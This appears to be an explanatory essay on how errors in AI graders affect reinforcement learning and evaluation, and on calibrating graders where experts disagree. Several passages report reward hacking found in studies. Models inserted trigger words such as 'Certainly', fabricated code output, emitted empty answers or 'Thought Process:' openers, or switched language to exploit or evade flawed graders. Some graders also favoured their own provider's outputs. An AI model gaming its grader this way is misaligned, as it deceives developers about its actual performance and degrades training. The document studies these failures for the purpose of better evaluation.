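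Training can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 8B, to write short Python programs. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts with a fixed probability. At 20%, the average score stayed within one point of the error-free 89.0. At 30%, it was two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The true drop at 20% could have been up to about three points, since the team did only a few runs. Reversing the results of individual attempts seemed to do more harm than reversing them all together.

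Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so their grader did not consistently make the same mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a grader with consistent errors to train small models to add and subtract long decimals.

| Error built into the grader | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy reached 85.6% |
| Random wrongful passes or rejections | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
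| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower learning |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to 0.6% |

The models learned to get around the consistent rejections. When the grader rejected English, one model began answering in Chinese, and another confused the language detector by repeating English words. Both still earned rewards only for correct answers, so they kept improving at arithmetic.

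When the grader consistently passed wrong answers, the models could earn rewards without being right. A model trained with the "Certainly" error usually added the word to otherwise normal reasoning, and the rewards then gave it little incentive to improve further. The "python" error was worse because the model using that word also tended to write code it couldn't run, make up the output and give that as its answer. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's effect depended on how common it was at the start and whether the answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

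The grader's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that passed wrong answers close to the right one, then changed it to accept near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided grader wrongly passed fewer answers at the start, so a developer choosing between the two by specificity would have picked it. But it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

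Similar failures occur with graders that nobody has sabotaged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, an AI grader tended to accept responses that only opened as if they were about to reason. After a model was trained with this grader, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the grader accepted.

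A consistent error does less harm if the model can't exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined programming tests that accept some wrong solutions. They found that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on other problems. Wrongful passes didn't become more common over 800 training steps, so the model gained reward from the weak tests without learning to exploit them.

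Wrong answer keys are another kind of consistent error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The researchers first rechecked the supposedly wrong keys and found that 16.4% were correct. Experiments that skip this step may make training look more tolerant of errors than it is.

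*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly used each model's most common wrong answer as the wrong key. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong keys but varied widely beyond that. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while performance on graph problems declined at 50%. An error rate that is tolerable for one model and subject may therefore be too high for another.

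A calibration set helps least with errors that the experts and the grader share. Suppose both tend to accept proofs that call a false step "standard". The labels would not reveal the error, the correction formulas would not remove it, and training would reward the model for writing more such proofs. When experts do catch proofs that the grader wrongly passed, what those proofs have in common matters more than how many there are. Three that all involve the same phrase are probably more dangerous than ten with unrelated errors.

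Occasional reliable checks during training can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used an error-free grader on every tenth step, most runs that had levelled off recovered. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Expert panels could not grade half of all training steps, so finding the exploitable error and fixing the grader would be more practical for proofs or medical advice.

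The grader's error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues, whose grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In a study of model training in medicine by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak grader credited the model with meeting more and more criteria. The share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a stronger grader showed no such trend. Labels collected before training describe answers that the model may no longer write. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, so developers would need to save part of their labelling budget for the end.

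## Calibrating a grader where experts legitimately differ

The correction formulas assume that every answer has one right verdict. Contested items don't have one, so developers have to decide how the grader should handle them before they can measure how well it does.

### What should the grader match?

Developers usually calibrate a grader against the experts' majority label. This leaves one label per item, and voting removes many individual slips. But the label doesn't show how close the vote was, and the grader is marked wrong when it agrees with the minority, even if the developers would hire an expert who holds that view.

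A grader can instead try to reproduce the spread of expert opinion. Each answer then gets a soft label, the share of experts who would pass it, and the grader returns a probability instead of a verdict. This preserves the difference between a close vote and a unanimous one. However, small panels measure the spread badly. If three of five experts pass an answer, the share among all qualified experts could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Most HealthBench cases have only two verdicts, so their soft labels could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A soft label also doesn't show whether a dissenter had a principled objection or misread the answer.

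Developers don't need a panel for every answer if they only want to know which grader predicts the spread better. Suppose a share p of experts would pass an answer and the grader's estimate is q. If one randomly chosen expert labels the answer 1 or 0, the average squared error of the grader's estimate is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term depends only on the experts, so it is the same for every grader. With p = 0.6, even a perfect estimate has an average error of 0.24, and a worse estimate has a larger one. One verdict per answer is therefore enough to rank graders, as long as developers assign the experts at random, but developers can't tell from it which answers are contested.

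A language model asked for a score from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number, and developers usually take the most likely one. If the model puts 45% on 4, 15% on 3 and 40% on 2, the most likely score is 4 but the average is 3.05. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that taking the average consistently worked better. But the probabilities reflect the model's own uncertainty, and it may be unsure how to score an answer even when every expert agrees.

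The most permissive target is any verdict a competent expert could defend. It never penalises a grader for taking the minority side of a real dispute, just as most professions don't penalise their own members for doing so. But individually defensible verdicts can add up to a bias. A grader could pass every contested answer from one company's model, reject every contested answer from a rival's, and make no errors by this standard. Developers could also make a weak grader look better by declaring more items contested.

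Finally, developers can adopt the standard of a chosen authority, such as a hospital's head of medicine or a written guideline. First Proof's editors did this when they ruled that a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone. Everyone then knows what standard the grader enforces, and the authority can answer for it. However, the labels don't show what other experts would accept, and a single person may apply the standard inconsistently, as the pathologists did in their repeat readings.

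The choice can decide which grader scores higher. Suppose five experts label 100 answers. They all agree on 60 and split three to two in favour of passing the other 40. A lenient grader is right on 54 of the 60 clear answers and passes all 40 contested ones. A strict grader is right on 59 of the clear answers but passes only 10 of the contested ones.

| What counts as a match | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
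|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | 94 | 69 |
| The verdict of a randomly chosen expert | 78 | 77 |
| Any verdict that at least one expert gave | 94 | 99 |
| The verdict of a senior expert who rejects all 40 contested answers | 54 | 89 |

The lenient grader leads by 25 points in the top row and trails by 35 in the bottom one, even though neither grader's verdicts changed. The strict grader made one mistake on the clear answers and the lenient grader made six, which is the only fact about their competence that doesn't depend on the target.

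### What a forced choice hides

The votes in this example don't show whether an expert who rejected an answer thinks that passing it would be a mistake, or found both verdicts reasonable and picked one because the form required it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how the choice of grader is affected when many raters find both verdicts reasonable. They attribute this indeterminacy to missing context and vague definitions, which leave a single rater with more than one acceptable reading of the task.

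Their model separates what raters believe from what they write down. For a yes-or-no question, each rater has a response set, which can be "yes" only, "no" only, or both. Raters who accept both have to pick one, and the model gives the probability that they pick each. An extension adds rater error. A split vote can therefore come from real differences in what raters accept, from how raters who accept both answers choose between them, or from mistakes.

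Suppose 30% of raters accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If the last group picks at random, the recorded vote is 45% "yes" and 55% "no". The same vote would result if 45% accepted only "yes" and 55% only "no", or if everybody accepted both and 45% happened to pick "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of response sets (the answers each rater accepts) fit the same forced-choice data, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when both answers are reasonable. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't identify the right combination.

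For the 40 answers discussed earlier, which three of five experts voted to pass, developers might count a verdict as acceptable if at least four of the five experts would accept it.

| What the experts would accept | Acceptable verdict | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two who rejected would also accept a pass; the other three insist on a pass | Pass | 94 | 69 |
| The three who passed would also accept a rejection; the other two insist on a rejection | Reject | 54 | 89 |

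The votes are identical in both rows, but the better grader is different.

This matters more because graders don't resolve a forced choice the way people do, or even the way other graders do. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model for a single answer and, separately, for every reasonable answer, ten times per item. They then estimated how often a model that chose the negative option as its single answer would also include the positive one when allowed to select both. For whether a summary was fluent, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. Two graders that would select the same set of reasonable answers can therefore still give different single answers.

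To measure the consequences, the team used standard agreement statistics to choose graders, then tested them on filtering, where the grader decides whether to suppress an output, and on estimating how common a property is. The person using the grader sets the rule for unclear cases. A moderator might suppress a comment if at least a fifth of raters would accept the label "toxic", while someone else might require half.

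In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, standard validation picked graders that performed as much as 31% worse than those picked with response sets. An August 2025 version, which covers eight models and reports a maximum of 30%, describes the worst case. On a set of possibly toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight by forced-choice agreement. Guerdan's code page gives a milder example, in which the best grader ranked fourth.

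These are the bad cases, but on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a standard statistic and the practical test picked the same grader. Comparing the distribution of votes instead of the majority also lost little until raters who chose the negative option would have accepted the positive one about 20% to 30% of the time.

Guerdan and colleagues also had to simulate people's response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They used the range of values they had measured in the models. If people are much more decisive than models, the real losses would be smaller. The tasks concerned properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity, not clinical or legal judgment. I would guess that physicians accept both verdicts fairly often when a conversation leaves out facts about the patient.

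The remedy takes little extra work. Where possible, developers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Otherwise they can ask raters to tick every verdict they would accept. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and tick-all ratings for about 100 items, then use them to estimate which verdicts raters would have accepted on the rest. This worked almost as well in the simulations. According to Guerdan's code page, ticking both boxes may be easier for raters than struggling to choose between yes and no, although long lists of options probably take them more time.

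### The alternative annotator test

Developers often want a yes-or-no answer to whether a grader can replace an expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. For each expert, the test measures whether the grader or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts.

1. At least three experts label the same 50 to 100 outputs, and the grader labels them too.
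2. The team sets one expert aside. For each output, it calculates what share of the remaining experts agree with the grader and what share agree with the expert it set aside.
3. It counts how often the grader does at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the grader. A tie counts for both.
4. It tests whether the grader's rate is higher than the expert's rate minus a margin. The margin is an allowance for the grader being cheaper and faster.
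5. It repeats this for every expert and adjusts for having run several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The average of the grader's rates in step 3 is the average advantage probability. It estimates how often the grader does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert, and developers can use it to compare graders.

Suppose three experts give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers. They agree unanimously on 76, and each expert is the lone dissenter on eight of the other 24. The grader sides with the majority on all 24 but contradicts all three experts on 15 of the 76. Compared with any one expert, the grader does better on eight answers, worse on 15 and equally well on 77. The grader therefore does at least as well as the expert on 85% of answers, while the expert does at least as well as the grader on 92%.

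If the team set the margin at 20 points, the seven-point gap is small enough. The gap's margin of error is about nine points, so the true gap is probably below 20. The grader also beats all three experts, so it passes the test, even though it contradicted the whole panel on about a fifth of the answers the panel agreed on. A team that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin and probably more answers.

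The test is also lenient toward graders when experts split. With three experts and yes-or-no verdicts, a grader can never lose to an expert on a split answer. If the team sets aside one of the two experts in the majority, the remaining two disagree, so any verdict matches exactly one of them and the grader ties. If the team sets aside the dissenter, the grader wins by joining the majority and ties by joining the dissenter. The grader therefore gains by always following the majority. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for subjective tasks that is meant to respect minority opinions.

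In their experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. The datasets had three to 13 annotators, ranging from crowd workers to experts. The team tried six models and four prompting techniques, so a pass means that the best of many combinations succeeded. A developer who tries many graders should check that the best one also passes on new answers.

### Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other

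Many papers make a looser version of the same argument. They conclude that a grader is good enough because it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. PRBench's graders met this standard in law and finance. A recent example is *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to find equations for scientific data. Its graders were each compared with the majority verdict of five experts on 135 items. Their kappas were 0.77 to 0.84, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

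That is good evidence that the graders do roughly what the experts do, because a grader that had misunderstood the task would not reach 0.8. If the experts' labels are acceptable for some purpose, a grader at parity with them may be a reasonable substitute.

But the comparison favours the grader, as it did in the Japanese study, because the reference labels contain fewer mistakes than one expert's verdicts. Suppose each expert errs independently on 10% of items, so that two experts agree on 82%. A grader that errs on 17% of items would agree with the majority of five experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, so it would appear to match them while making 1.7 times as many mistakes as each expert.

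Using the range makes the standard even easier to meet. Five experts form ten pairs, and a grader is within the range if its agreement with the experts is higher than that of the least consistent pair. Adding a careless expert would lower the bottom of the range and make every grader look better. The alternative annotator test avoids both problems by comparing the grader and the expert with the same people.

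Even a fair comparison measures only how often the grader and the experts differ, not where. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 answers and split on 20 that are truly contested. A grader contradicts them on 10 of the 80 clear answers and sides with each expert on half of the contested ones. It then agrees with each expert on 80 answers, as often as they agree with each other, but half of its 20 disagreements with each expert are errors on clear answers, while the experts' disagreements with each other are all legitimate.

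Matching the experts' agreement with each other is a very low standard when they agree poorly. Two of the psychologists who judged cognitive distortions had a kappa of 0.11, which a nearly random grader could match. Under this standard too, a grader gets credit for mistakes it shares with the experts.

Parity also does not measure whether a grader is strict or lenient. Strict and lenient experts on a panel partly cancel each other out, but a single grader applies the same bias to every answer. Replacing the whole panel with that grader can therefore shift a benchmark score or a training reward, even if the grader would have fitted in well as one member.

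### How the choice of expert changes the result

A medical study shows how much can depend on which expert sets the standard. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered the shortened conversations, and the same four then graded all 200 responses. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, instead of giving a confident answer.

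Three physicians, Afrasyab and two independent clinicians, labelled 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. One independent clinician considered 52% of the responses appropriate and the other 70%. By majority vote, 54% were appropriate, but this figure mostly reflects the stricter clinician's view, because Afrasyab agreed with that clinician on 47 of the 50 responses.

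| Grader | Share it considered appropriate | Compared with stricter clinician | Compared with majority | Compared with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +30 | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 | +26 | +10* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 | +18 | +2* |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 | +12* | −4* |

*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

All four graders were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, and three were clearly more lenient than the majority. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter than that clinician. A team that had hired only the stricter clinician would conclude that AI graders overstate how safe these models are, but with only the other clinician, it would conclude that three of the four graders were about right.

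The choice of clinician could also affect which grader the team picks. Gemini had the second-highest kappa with the stricter clinician (0.43) and the lowest with the more lenient one (0.27), while Grok had the highest with both. These rankings are tentative because, with only 50 responses, the intervals overlap heavily.

As a grader, Grok agreed more with the stricter of two clinicians (kappa 0.55) than the clinicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.47). By the usual parity argument, it is as good as an expert. Yet it credited 14 percentage points more of the responses than the stricter clinician did. Whether that is a fault depends on whose standard is right, since the more lenient clinician credited 18 points more than the stricter one.

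Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The 50 responses answered 33 different shortened conversations. Afrasyab found that the deletion had cut 24 of them off mid-word. Fourteen could still be answered with the information that remained, and seven were tasks such as rewriting a text, which don't call for expressing uncertainty. Experts who disagree about such items may be reacting to a badly posed question. But when Afrasyab kept only the clinical cases that really lacked information, the gap between graders and physicians grew from 21 to 29 points.

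Across all four models together, there was also significant evidence that graders favoured responses from their own provider. GPT-5.5, for example, rated 86% of its own responses appropriate, while the other three graders rated 70% of them appropriate on average. GPT-5.5 was a lenient grader in general, and adjusting for this reduces the gap to about 10 percentage points, which is not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. A standard that accepts any defensible verdict would miss this kind of bias.

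### One set of predictions, two sets of labels

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the labels by comparing the same graders' verdicts with two sets of labels. They extracted research plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked 12 models whether each plan was sound. The first set of labels came from the soundness scores of the conference reviewers, who had read the full papers, including the results. For 327 of the plans, machine-learning researchers provided a second set after reading only the plan, as the models had.

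The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that the two sets of labels match on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%, with a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers were harsher than the conference reviewers, judging 50 of the 119 plans with favourable reviewer scores unsound and accepting only 17 of the 208 with unfavourable ones. A study's results may have reassured the reviewers about a plan that looks weak by itself.

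Models were far too willing to approve flawed plans, and the choice of expert labels hardly changed this finding. On average, the models approved 65.3% of the plans the reviewers labeled unsound and 64.8% of those the researchers labeled unsound. The choice of labels did change which model scored best on macro-F1, a measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight. The strict prompt told models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

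| Labels | Best model, ordinary prompt | Best model, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (65.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (63.3) |
| Researchers who saw only the plan | GPT-5.4 (68.4) | Claude Opus 4.6 (67.8) |
| Plans on which both agree | GPT-5.4 (70.8) | Gemini 3 Flash (69.1) |

Some of these leads are tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.7 points ahead of GPT-5.4 by the reviewers' labels, and three models were within 0.3 points of each other in the bottom right cell. GPT-5.4's lead by the researchers' labels was larger, at 6.2 points over the next model.

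The choice of labels also affected how useful the strict prompt appeared. It raised the models' average macro-F1 by 1.5 points measured against the reviewers' labels and by 7.6 points against the researchers' labels. A large effect that appears under both sets of labels, such as the models' leniency, is fairly safe to report. Choosing between two good graders or prompts requires labels from the people whose judgment the grader is supposed to replace.

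Only one researcher judged each plan, so nobody knows how many of the 67 mismatches reflect legitimate disagreement and how many are mistakes. The team had also dropped papers with middling scores or reviewers who disagreed, which probably removed many of the cases where experts would legitimately differ.

### Reporting agreed and contested items separately

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by reporting results on contested answers separately from accuracy on clear ones. In the five-expert example, the lenient grader is right on 90% of the clear answers and passes 100% of the contested ones, while the strict grader is right on 98% and passes 25%. Readers can then see which grader makes fewer mistakes and how lenient each is on contested answers, and apply their own standard.

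Researchers already do parts of this. Ho and colleagues report results for the plans on which both sets of labels agree, and Afrasyab compares the graders with each clinician separately. Neither study tests whether such reporting leads developers to choose better graders, but it at least prevents them from hiding their choice of standard in an average.

It is hard to separate contested items from clear ones using only a few expert labels. If 20% of qualified experts would reject an answer, three experts will still pass it unanimously about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). And if three experts each mislabel 5% of clear answers, about 14% of those answers will look disputed. Developers should therefore put an item through adjudication before calling it contested. It also helps to ask each expert which verdicts they would accept, because items where everyone accepts both verdicts need different treatment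 from items where two camps each think the other is wrong.

### Abstaining

A grader could also decline to judge some answers and pass them to an expert. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested abstention in a related setting, with models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers accepted an answer only if the model's confidence was above a threshold, and they used labelled questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted answers stayed below a chosen limit.

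With 1,000 labelled questions from one dataset and an error limit of 20%, a single threshold for five models accepted only 6.8% of the answers. Using half of the labels to retrain the confidence measure raised this to 37.6%. Results were better when thresholds were set for single models, and the three most accurate models on this dataset each had about half of their answers accepted at the 20% limit. With a limit of 10%, no common threshold qualified on any dataset.

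Without the guarantee, a threshold that works on the labelled questions can let through too many errors on new ones. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds this way, the error rate on new questions exceeded the limit in 14 of 36 cases, compared with one of 20 with the guarantee.

These were small open models, and a stronger grader might qualify for many more answers. The bigger obstacle is that the labels came from an AI grader that compared each answer with a key, so every question had one right answer. Confidence there indicates whether the model is likely to be right, but a grader can be very confident about an answer even when experts disagree on it.

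To abstain on contested items, a grader has to learn from examples of expert disagreement, not only from its own uncertainty. In Afrasyab's data, all four graders rated 31 of the 50 responses appropriate, but the stricter clinician agreed on 74% of those and the more lenient one on 84%. If the graders had abstained only when they disagreed with each other, they would have judged all 31, including those a clinician disagreed with.

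### Withholding reward

Developers might leave contested answers out of the reward during training, so that the model doesn't learn to favour one defensible view because a panel happened to prefer it. None of the studies in this section trained a model this way, so the case for it is based on reasoning about how training works.

Withholding a reward is different from giving a reward of zero. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are clearly acceptable and score 1, three are clearly unacceptable and score 0, and two are contested. If the contested attempts also score 0, the group's average is 0.375, and training discourages them exactly as much as the bad ones. If they receive 0.5, the average of the other six, they equal the group's average, and training neither encourages nor discourages them.

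Developers could also use the soft label as the reward, so that an answer that 60% of experts would pass scores 0.6. This gives the model some feedback on every answer, but it also trains the model to seek the widest approval. In a field with two schools of thought, that means always siding with the larger one or writing so vaguely that neither side objects.

Either approach requires identifying contested answers among thousands of new ones that no expert has read, which may be the hardest part. Surface features did little to identify the disputed cases in HealthBench. A grader trained on soft labels might do better, but an estimate of 0.6 could mean that experts would split or that the grader can't tell whether the answer is correct. If developers withhold the reward in both cases, they lose the training signal on difficult answers that an expert could have settled.
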